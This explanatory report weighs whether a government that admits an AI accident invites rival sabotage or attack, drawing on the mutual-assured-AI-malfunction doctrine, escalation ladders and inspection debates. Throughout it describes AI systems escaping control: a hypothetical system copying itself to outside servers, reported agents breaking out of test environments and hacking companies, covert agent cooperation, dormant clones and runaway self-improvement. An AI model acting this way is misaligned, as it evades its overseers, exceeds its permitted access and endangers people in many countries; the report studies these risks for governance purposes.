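# Would Admitting an AI Accident Invite Foreign Sabotage or Attack?

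## What is the fear, and what does it assume?

Some strategists expect that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. A rival that believes this has a motive to sabotage the leading project, or even to strike the data centers that house it. Advanced AI systems may also escape their developers' control, which would endanger people in many countries, and the usual advice is to report such dangers early. A state that tells a rival about an AI accident may help to contain the damage and prevent a misunderstanding, but it may also give the rival a reason to attack.

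Suppose a government learns that an AI system in a domestic data center copied itself overnight to outside servers. Engineers noticed, traced the copies and shut the system down after six hours. They think they found every copy, and nobody seems to have been harmed. A rival state with its own AI projects watches this country's projects closely. Should the government tell the rival what happened?

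The invented case resembles a real one. On 21 July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into another company's systems. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind. At least one proposed procedure would settle the invented case quickly. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* recommends escalating immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) leave the developer's possession or the developer loses control.

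### Accident, loss of control, near miss

An AI accident is an unintended event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its limits. The invented case became an accident when the first copy left the building. Loss of control is a narrower term for cases in which a system acts outside what its operators authorized and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The invented case probably counts as loss of control too, because six hours is a long time for software that can copy itself.

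A near miss is an accident that somebody stops before it does serious harm. Whether this accident was a near miss depends on what the copies did in those six hours and whether any survive, and the government may not know either answer for weeks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that even after operators contain a system that is working against them, it may leave dormant clones on other devices.

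Other writers define loss of control differently. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so a six-hour incident would hardly qualify. An American bill of September 2025, summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, would include a system that merely operates beyond its intended scope. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found existing definitions so diverse that it proposed three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. This is a practical problem for a diplomat drafting a notice, because a reader may take "loss of control" to mean that nobody can regain control of the system when the ministry means only that it lost control for one night.

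### Whom to tell, and who may speak first

In this report, an admission means telling another state, privately or publicly, that an AI accident has happened. The risk depends a good deal on who is told.

A private notice to the rival lets the government explain itself and answer questions. It also lets the rival's leaders decide to do nothing without their own public watching. But it gives technical facts to the state best placed to exploit them. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposes a voluntary channel for such notices, run by civilian agencies and limited to technical information about incidents.

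Telling allies could bring help in tracing the copies while the rival stays uninformed, at least for a time. But each additional government that knows could leak the news, and a rival that hears it second-hand may wonder why nobody told it directly.

A public statement warns the owners of the outside servers, who may be anywhere, but it also informs criminals. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that people who find dangerous abilities in AI models can alert malicious actors to them by going public too early. A public statement also presses the rival's leaders to respond in public.

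The government may not get to choose whether to admit an accident, because a company can disclose it first. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the platform Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July 2026, and that OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. They think state laws on incident reporting arguably did not apply. A company can also tell a foreign government directly. According to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, OpenAI told Australia in September that its agents had hacked into the country's healthcare system in June.

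Where AI companies have a duty to report accidents, they report to domestic authorities. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its item on loss of control, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. The invented case would not be covered by that item, though another, on models that deceive their developers, might apply. Chinese companies are subject to several mandatory reporting rules, often with short deadlines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Beijing may therefore be more likely than Washington to learn of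 an accident before the public does, although the generative-AI rules in that survey mainly concern illegal content and misuse.

### Kinds of attack, and ways to deter them

Sabotage is deliberate, usually covert, damage to a project. For example, hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that gives this example, sets out the doctrine of mutual assured AI malfunction, under which rivals deter a state's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. Its term "maiming attack" covers everything from covert tampering to missile strikes.

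A preventive attack is meant to stop a danger that may arise later. For example, a rival might bomb a data center this year because the AI trained there might bring dominance in three years. A preemptive attack is meant to stop a danger that the attacker believes is imminent. A rival might knock out the outside servers tonight because it thinks the escaped copies are about to disable its power grid. An admission could move a rival from preventive to preemptive reasoning by making the danger seem hours away rather than years.

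Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack, either by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial persuades the rival that an attack would achieve little. For example, the "AGI Rideout" strategy from RAND, an American research organization, would make the country's AI ecosystem resilient enough to absorb disruption. Deterrence by punishment persuades the rival that an attack would do it more harm than good. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes this approach when it recommends that the United States commit in advance to sanctions and diplomatic consequences for attacks on its AI infrastructure.

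### The five assumptions

For the government in the invented case to be right to keep quiet out of fear of attack, five things must hold:

1. The rival did not already know about the accident.
2. The admission raises the rival's estimate of the danger.
3. The rival believes that an attack would reduce the danger.
4. The rival accepts the risk of retaliation.
5. Silence would have been safer.

If any of these five assumptions is false, the fear is unfounded. An attack might still come, but either the admission would not have caused it or silence would not have prevented it. Each assumption can be likely while all five together are not. If a planner gave each one a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 17% (0.7^5). These figures are illustrative, and a 17% chance of a strike on a nuclear power would still be worrying.

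The first assumption is that the rival doesn't already know about the accident. States spy on each other's important projects, and Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. In the invented case, the copies also reached outside servers, whose owners keep logs. Hugging Face detected its intruder and announced the breach before OpenAI said anything. Still, a rival might have seen odd network traffic without knowing that an AI system produced it, in which case an admission would tell it something new.

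The effect on the rival's estimate of danger is harder to predict, because an admission reveals several things at once. It shows that the system was capable enough to get out, which may suggest that the project is further along than the rival had thought. It also shows that the operators failed to hold the system but shut it down in six hours, and a rival that had feared worse might be relieved. Much depends on what the rival already believes. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that perceptions could drive a preventive attack even if no AI system can deliver lasting dominance. They cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. A rival may therefore not accept a government's claim that the accident was only a company's mistake.

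An attack might reduce the danger if the danger is the project itself, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) casts doubt on whether a state could eliminate a rival's AI program. Secrecy can make a project easier to hit. Katzke and Futerman observe that tight security probably requires extreme centralization, which leaves a project more exposed to a single strike. If the danger is the escaped copies, bombing the data center they came from would not affect them. A rival worried about the copies would want to reach the servers where they run, which may be in third countries, or get help from the engineers who built the system. The need for their help is a reason to cooperate with the state that had the accident.

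The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, so the risk of retaliation is a serious obstacle to either attacking the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* includes this among its reasons to doubt that states would go to preventive war over AI. But Patell and Guest say a government might accept the risk of nuclear escalation if it expected a rival's AI to end its own sovereignty. Experts disagree widely on how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and his coauthors at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Hiwot Demelash treat the risk as depending on a set of variables, which seems sensible. An accident that the owner ended in six hours is much less serious than the threat to national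 survival that would make nuclear risk look acceptable.

Silence has its own dangers. If the escaped copies had reached the rival's networks, the rival would have seen an unexplained intrusion from abroad. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, told Channel 4 News that the United States and China need a way to convince each other that such a hack came from autonomous agents and was not an intentional attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing made much the same point. Officials seem to share the concern. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, reports that the two governments' negotiators proposed a notification system for, among other things, acts by autonomous systems that could be misread as attacks. Silence looks safer only if the rival did not detect the copies and the secret holds. A government should not count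 on secrecy if it cannot stop a company, a server owner or an ally from talking.

### Who has stated the fear?

Few writers on AI emergencies state this fear explicitly. It is mostly an inference from deterrence theory. If states might attack because of what they believe about a rival's AI, then news that changes those beliefs could lead to an attack.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) comes closest to stating this fear. It describes a world where countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI development because they fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage or develop misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended. Admitting an accident gives rivals evidence for the second fear, whatever its effect on the first. But the passage is about developing dangerous systems, so applying it to the reporting of an accident is an inference.

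Gruetzemacher sets geopolitics aside, but remarks that an out-of-control system entrenched across the world will require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". A state might therefore act on foreign soil to contain another state's accident. He does not discuss whether that prospect would discourage the other state from reporting the accident.

Advocates of notification tend to worry about risks other than sabotage or attack. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous system malfunctioning in the South China Sea and assumes that Washington would want Beijing to know the behavior was unintended. He sees China's history of ignoring hotlines in past crises as the obstacle. Elmgren and Koh write that a key American concern would be that Beijing might demand concessions in return for taking part. Neither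 piece discusses whether a notice could provoke an attack. RAND's published summary of Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting and calls for more international coordination, but it doesn't discuss that possibility either.

The same reasoning appears openly at the level of companies. Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, that the worst outcome would be for firms to hide vulnerabilities because they feared that a report would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. The government in the invented case has a similar fear, but of a foreign air force rather than a regulator.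 The parallel is loose, because a regulator has legal authority over a firm, while a rival state has none over another government. Officials who hold this fear would have little reason to publish it, so its rarity in print is weak evidence about what governments think.

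## Does mutual assured AI malfunction threaten a state that has an AI accident?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the fullest account of the deterrence theory behind the fear. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The "malfunction" in their doctrine, mutual assured AI malfunction, is one that a rival inflicts on a project. The paper is mainly about deliberate bids for dominance, so it is less clear whether a project that malfunctions by itself faces the same threat.

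### Success and failure both count as threats

Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it can speed up all its military research at once, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it might find a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons. Their examples include sensors that reveal submarines and missile defenses that could stop a retaliatory strike. They call the result a strategic monopoly, in which the winner decides the fate of every other state. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including countries that had no part in building it. A rival therefore has a motive to disable the project before anyone knows which would happen.

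Two critics of the doctrine, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that one state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a short lead could become a long one through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors without human help. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja 2025), Hendrycks had described how a company with about 200 researchers might suddenly have 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed, which on paper is the labor of 10 million people. Progress would not rise in proportion, because experiments also need chips and time, but a rival's planners could hardly ignore the possibility.

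*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) treats both domination by a rival and an uncontrolled AI system as threats to a state's survival, so a government may not calm a rival by showing that its project is clumsier than the rival had feared. Let p be the chance that the project reaches superintelligence and q the chance that its developers would control the result. Let D be the harm that domination would do to the rival and L the harm that an uncontrolled system would do to it. The rival's expected harm is then p(qD + (1 − q)L). An accident lowers q, which reduces the expected harm only if the rival thinks D is greater than L. If it thinks the two harms are equal, the expression simplifies to pD, and the accident changes the rival's estimate only through what it reveals about the project's progress.

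### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly serious hostile acts. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building and where. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on a rival's technology is an intelligence agency's job even when the stakes are low. Hendrycks told Frazier that American AI was "basically an open book" to China. A state that has an accident should probably assume that its rivals are already spying on it.

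The next step is covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run. If it works, the developers may mistake the damage for their own error. A government whose AI system misbehaves therefore cannot at first rule out that a rival tampered with it, and an accident notice that mentions this possibility may sound like an accusation.

In an overt cyberattack, the attacker disables a data center, or the power plant that supplies it, without disguising the attack. Power plants also serve cities, which is why Hendrycks and his coauthors want states to build data centers far from where people live. Hendrycks compared this to the Cold War idea of city avoidance, under which each side would aim its nuclear weapons at the other's military bases and spare the cities.

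Physical strikes on data centers or power plants are the next step. Hendrycks called them "pretty needless", since a cyberattack could do the same work with less risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by critics of the AI race, describes them as the doctrine's last resort. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The step after strikes is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI.

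A state does not have to escalate one step at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The danger of admitting an accident could therefore depend on which rival hears about it. China has its own AI projects to protect and, presumably, good options for milder action. A state with neither has less to lose from a larger conflict over AI.

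The escalation ladder is a forecast based on states' incentives, not any government's declared policy. In an appendix to the paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks, and Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, not what Chinese officials were thinking at the time.

### The threat comes before any attack

The doctrine's abbreviation, MAIM, deliberately echoes MAD, the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAD, each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither has a reason to strike first. Each side threatens to retaliate, so a state can avoid punishment by not attacking.

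Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, rivals disrupt a project whenever they perceive it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call it preemption, but much of it would strictly be prevention, since a project might still be a year or more from superintelligence when rivals sabotaged it.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that states could not rely on retaliation over AI as they do over nuclear weapons, and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured AI malfunction does not depend on retaliation or on identifying the attacker. A developer that expects sabotage to end its project has a reason to be cautious, whoever the saboteur might be.

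Mutual assured AI malfunction has the weakness of depending so much on what states believe about each other's projects. Nuclear rivals have built instruments to detect a missile launch, but a state has to judge whether a foreign AI project is dangerous without having run its software, relying on intercepted messages, satellite pictures and guesses about intentions. A government's own admission of an AI accident is likely to weigh heavily in that judgment, whereas admitting a fire at a missile base would not normally give a rival a reason to launch.

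Deterrence also works by influencing choices, such as whether to launch missiles or start a recursion. A government cannot simply choose not to have accidents, although fear of sabotage may encourage it to work more slowly, which can make them rarer. After an accident, a rival might still attack to prevent another or to make an example of the project, but neither motive is as strong as the need to stop a system that is still running.

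In the September 2026 newspaper column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth borrows an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling that allows for accidents. Two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, because both would burn, but each can raise the risk of a fire that nobody intends. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". When a state admits an AI accident, a small fire may already be burning in the room, and the other state must judge whether a hostile act would put it out or spread it.

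### Which reading of the doctrine covers accidents?

The broadest sentence in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that a state can expect rivals to disable its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". An accident could easily meet that condition, because one rival's belief is enough, the belief need not be correct, and the sentence sets no standard for what is acceptable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also mention accidents almost directly in the executive summary, where they write that a state that inadvertently loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers all the others, and that the others may respond by threatening sabotage.

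Elsewhere, *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a narrower threat. The warning in its summary concerns projects that are already bids for superiority, and the paper singles out intelligence recursion as the activity to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja later called this a red line, meaning an act that a state has said or implied will bring a response. They write that if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation without human involvement, disruption "would clearly be warranted". The original paper uses the words "red line" only once, for the open release of AI models with the skills of an expert virologist.

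A table in the paper that matches dangers to remedies is the best evidence for the narrow reading. It pairs "loss of recursion control" with deterrence, and "unleashed AI agents", meaning AI systems that act outside anyone's control, with nonproliferation. In the paper, nonproliferation means keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors through controls on chips, protection of model weights and safeguards in the models. States would cooperate on it because they all gain. On this reading, a government with an escaped agent should expect its rivals to want better security at its laboratories, and perhaps to offer help.

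The table supports only a limited conclusion, though. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduce unleashed agents with the example of one person who releases a capable agent without safeguards. They do not discuss an agent that escapes from a leading national project, which would be both a public danger and a sign of what the project can do. The table also lists the remedies they recommend for each danger, not what would trigger a state to act, and a frightened general staff may not follow those recommendations.

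Hendrycks's interview supports a reading in between. When Frazier suggested that superhuman skill in cyberattacks or biological weapons would be enough to trigger the doctrine, Hendrycks said it would depend. He said biological skills worry superpowers mainly because terrorists might get them, which gives superpowers a reason to cooperate, while some cyber abilities might prompt sabotage. He was more concerned about systems that could find nuclear submarines or mobile missile launchers. He judged abilities by whether they threatened a superpower's survival and did not ask whether the system had misbehaved.

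Nobody has defined precisely what would provoke sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja regard some vagueness as useful. They observe that American generals have suggested a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and that no rival seems eager to test the limit. They reject thresholds as vague as "AGI", however, and expect continuing talks between governments to make the lines clearer. Vagueness deters a government that is deciding whether to take a risk, because it will stay well back from the line, but it is much less useful to a government that has been brought near the line by an accident and must quickly decide what to tell a rival.

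### Three accidents under the doctrine

**An escaped agent**, as in the invented case of the overnight copies, falls under nonproliferation in the table. There are real examples besides OpenAI's escaped models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also got out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. *Making AI safer is not impossible*, in Hindustan Times, reports that even Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a model.

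An escape could alarm a rival by revealing what the AI can do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say a state could gain sweeping advantages from weapons such as an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly and completely destroys a country's critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into one company is very far from that, but one that broke through a series of well-defended networks in a night would look like an early version of it, even if its owner apologized. The rival's reaction would then depend less on the escape itself than on how capable the agent was and whose networks it entered.

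In a **runaway recursion**, a laboratory has let AI systems design their successors, and its developers no longer understand or control what the systems are doing. Deterrence applies to this case on every reading of the paper. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would have good reason for grave concern, because a loss of control would threaten them too. To explain what went wrong, the government must disclose that it was running a recursion, which was itself forbidden.

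The rival's response would depend on whether the recursion was still running. David Abecassis, another critic, has argued that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If they are right, a rival that hears about a recursion still under way has time to act and a strong motive. If the developers have already shut it down, the rival learns of a failed attempt and would mainly worry about a second one. The government would then need to show that it had stopped for good, and an admission alone cannot show that.

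The definition also leaves a large gray area. It covers only fully autonomous research, not AI-assisted research, but a laboratory whose systems do most of the work may look much the same from outside as one whose systems do all of it. A government that reported an accident in a partly automated laboratory might believe it was well short of the red line while its rival believed the opposite.

**A failure in an ordinary commercial service.** Suppose an AI system that handles payments for a chain of banks sends thousands of transfers to the wrong accounts before anyone stops it. The failure may cause more measurable damage than the escaped agent did. But the doctrine gives a rival no reason to attack, because the system offers no route to dominance and the failure does not suggest that it is about to escape human control. The paper's proposals for opening projects to inspection are partly meant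 to help states tell dangerous projects from data centers that merely run consumer services.

A company may train its most advanced models and run its commercial services in the same buildings, so a rival might suspect that a report about payments was a cover story for something worse, but it would need other evidence to support that suspicion. Failures of this kind are likely to be the most common, and fear of sabotage is a poor reason not to report them.

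### What the paper contains about reporting

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not discuss whether a state should report an AI accident to other states, or how a rival should treat such a report. Their pages on loss of control describe three ways it could happen: people gradually hand over decisions, someone unleashes an agent, or operators lose control of a recursion. The remedies they discuss are mostly technical work on making AI systems follow instructions and on steering a recursion. The appendix answers questions about the strategy, including whether it amounts to a call for attacks, but none about disclosing accidents.

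Two passages in *Superintelligence Strategy* come close to this subject. One recommends that AI companies and their own government share information about incidents. The other supports crisis hotlines between states, but for incidents involving military drones. A hotline for AI accidents would be a small extension of that proposal, and its omission may just be an oversight. In the interview, Hendrycks also supported reporting to one's own government. He imagined White House officials hearing about a big new Chinese project without knowing how far American companies had got, because nobody requires the companies to tell them.

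The omission leaves the doctrine incomplete for a state that has had an AI accident. The threat of sabotage would encourage that state to be honest if rivals treated a prompt report as a sign of good faith, but to conceal the accident if they treated the report as proof of an unacceptable risk. Everything in the paper is compatible with either response. The paper does list defining escalation thresholds and signaling intent among the "wicked problems" of deterrence, meaning open-ended problems that no technical fix will settle.

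### Misaligned AI as a motive in its own right

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, which they call "Threat of Sabotage," states threaten to sabotage each other's AI development, and Barnett and Scher expect this to keep AI progress slow. They acknowledge that the scenario resembles MAIM, so their idea is not entirely independent of it. But they have no stake in MAIM's success, because they favor an internationally agreed halt. MIRI, a nonprofit, expects superintelligence built in the near term to end in catastrophe by default.

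In that world, fear of a rival's misaligned AI could motivate sabotage even without fear that the rival will gain a strategic advantage. This makes the escaped agent more serious than it appears in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's table. A state that feared misaligned AI would care mainly about whether the system had pursued goals its makers never gave it, and not much about whether the accident happened during a recursion. An escape is some evidence that the system had pursued such goals. It would be weak evidence if the agent had merely followed a badly written instruction, which is one reason a technical explanation might help.

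Barnett and Scher also think this danger would remain after a political settlement. Even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to use AI to dominate each other, they might still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons and build systems that nobody could control. A government's AI accidents could therefore alarm a rival even if that rival believed the government had no hostile plans.

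Mutual assured AI malfunction is stable only if states can detect and stop a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time a country would need to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. Admitting an accident could make a rival doubt that it can do this. If the accident involved a system that the rival's spies had not known about, the rival would learn that its monitoring had failed and might miss the next breakout too. The news would be less disturbing if the rival had already been watching the system.

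Still, Barnett and Scher are far from certain that states would act on either fear. Deterrence, as they describe it, needs red lines that others can monitor, that the parties have communicated clearly, and that correspond to something they want to prevent. An accident fits these conditions badly. They note that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that past sabotage of weapons projects typically happened in wartime. They nevertheless rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as only moderate because development would be slower.

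They also ask which "warning shots", meaning alarming events that fall short of catastrophe, might move states from threats of sabotage to a joint system for stopping dangerous AI work, and whether a warning shot about misaligned AI would differ in this respect from one about the balance of power. The difference could be considerable. A state that gains a sudden military advantage has little reason to give it up, whereas a system that escapes its makers' control endangers them too, so they may want their rival's help.

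## What does the debate over the doctrine say about transparency?

Mutual assured AI malfunction would be dangerous if states had to rely only on spies to judge each other's AI projects. A government may overrate a rival's project and sabotage something harmless, or underrate it and act too late. The doctrine's proponents therefore want transparency, which means letting other states see what an AI project is doing. Inspections and admitting accidents are both forms of transparency, but nearly all of the debate has been about inspections.

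### The case for inspection

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of attack gives a state leverage to demand that a rival admit inspectors. If the rival refuses, the state will judge the project from its spies' reports. Because spies make mistakes, a developer with nothing to hide should prefer the inspectors.

Openness would also protect ordinary AI services, which a frightened rival might otherwise sabotage along with the dangerous projects. Hendrycks and his coauthors compare inspection to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show they were not hiding missiles.

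Inspections can expose secrets, because a human expert who reads a laboratory's code cannot forget it and may pass it on. The paper proposes sending an AI system instead, an idea it calls speculative. The system would examine the code and commands on site and then issue a short verdict, perhaps revealing only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models.

Hendrycks and his coauthors do not want the standoff to last for decades. They think a state that wants the benefits of more capable AI would gain by accepting verification (checks on its claims that do not rely on its word), because this would lower the risk of sabotage. They hope rivals could eventually build superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreed division of the benefits.

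Hendrycks and Khoja developed this into a reply to critics in September 2025. They call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation because the fear of sabotage gives states a strong reason to build verification systems, which they would otherwise be slow to do. They also argue that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt to AI development unless they could detect cheating and stop it, so the ability to sabotage would make such an agreement enforceable. If a state fortified its project and dismissed demands for openness, they write, its rivals would have ample confirmation that it was belligerent. But a government that has just had an accident might refuse to answer questions out of embarrassment, and rivals could mistake that for belligerence.

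### Is the leverage argument circular?

David Abecassis accepts that states will not sit idly by while a rival builds superintelligence. But in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that the leverage argument runs in a circle:

1. To deter a rival, a state threatens to attack if the rival crosses a red line.
2. The threat works only if the state can tell when the rival has crossed it.
3. With AI, the state cannot tell without seeing inside the rival's project.
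4. Seeing inside the project is what the threat was supposed to achieve.

The argument depends on the third step, and Abecassis gives four reasons for it. A model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, even if its makers didn't intend that. Laboratories can hand over research to their systems gradually, so no single change looks like the start of a recursion. A model can gain abilities after its main training, through further training or added tools. Even developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

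Abecassis sees only one way around this problem, which is to threaten something other than the laboratories. A state could threaten a rival's ports, for example, until the rival opens its laboratories, and would not need to monitor them to make the threat. He thinks this would be unprecedented, that states would resist it as blackmail, and that any resulting openness would need the closest scrutiny. He would rather draw the red lines much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which outsiders can observe. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

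Hendrycks and Khoja answer Abecassis on other points but not on this one. A reply can be drawn from their claim that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and mature into international verification. Spying gives a rough picture of the rival's project, which is enough to support a rough threat. The threat brings some access, and better access allows more precise red lines. On this account, the circle is a gradual process, provided that spying is good enough to start it.

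Transparency may be good enough for only one side. Hendrycks has said that American AI is nearly an open book to China, but nobody in this debate makes the same claim about Chinese AI. The doctrine's leverage might therefore work better for Beijing than for Washington.

An accident report would change this exchange considerably, because it gives the rival direct evidence of what is going on inside a project without any spying or inspection. A rival that had only vague suspicions could then demand to examine a particular system. The government that reported the overnight copies should probably expect such a demand, and should decide beforehand how much it would show.

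### What outsiders can observe

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that even a determined state would often misjudge its rival's progress. He thinks the doctrine relies too heavily on counting chips, computing power and data centers, when new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways to learn from data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost much less to develop than comparable American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues that rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead, because AI "escapes easy counting" in a way that planes and missiles do not.

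Arnold has three further worries. A breakthrough might be over before anyone abroad understood it. The work is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States, and a foreign intelligence service would have to watch them all. Spying can also provoke a crisis itself, because a spy who learns how far a rival has got can also steal its methods.

Observers can raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and activate their plans for sabotage, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. American spies could also miss a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first. Since missing a real advance could be fatal, a nervous government will tend to risk acting on a false alarm.

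Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict in a race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their doctrine. They are right, and a race without inspection would be worse. But a mistaken observation is more dangerous when states follow a doctrine of acting on what they see. Their answer therefore depends on inspection being available in time, and Arnold objects that the AI inspectors do not yet exist and might not exist until AI has passed the critical thresholds.

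If Arnold is right, accident reports would be unusually useful to a rival, because they show what a system actually did rather than what a laboratory has enough chips to train. However, Arnold also expects states to try to avoid sabotage by spreading false information that makes them look less advanced. A rival that shared this expectation would assume that any report understated what the system could do.

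Outsiders might be able to partly check a report. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes that analysts monitor the risk of loss of control with "indications and warning", a method intelligence agencies use to look for early signs of a threat. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) looks for such signs in public sources, including users' transcripts of an AI system manipulating them or refusing to comply. Such sources presumably work best for systems the public uses. A secret government project would leave fewer traces, so a rival would have to either trust the report or ask to inspect.

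### Promises instead of threats

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, would drop the threat of attack, and he suggests that the United States and China formally pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment when a rival would have to attack or submit. He thinks the real danger is a growing series of separate harms, some caused by criminals and others by AI systems that escape control, and he wants a system of "reporting and sensing" to identify these risks. If he is right about the gradual path, an accident report would be one of many, and a rival would have less reason to read it as a sign that dominance was near.

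Mazarr, a RAND expert, asked ChatGPT to summarize his strategy. His essay quotes the summary's claim that threats of disruption risk amplifying the dangers of the transition by "encouraging secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability", and he adds, "Nicely said." The claim has no separate evidence behind it, but it is plausible, and Arnold independently reaches a similar view. He writes that where superintelligence would bring dominance, each side has a strong incentive to be extremely secretive.

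Hendrycks and Khoja put little faith in promises. They write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust without asking how a state might deliberately build it. They concede that this would be hard, because a penalty that deters a government from breaking its word today might seem trivial once AI had made the country vastly richer and stronger, and because the leaders who gave the promise will eventually leave office. But they think modest reassurance could be enough while a rival is still unsure whether dominance is possible at all. Mazarr himself says promises alone would not solve the problem, because the two governments trust each other too little.

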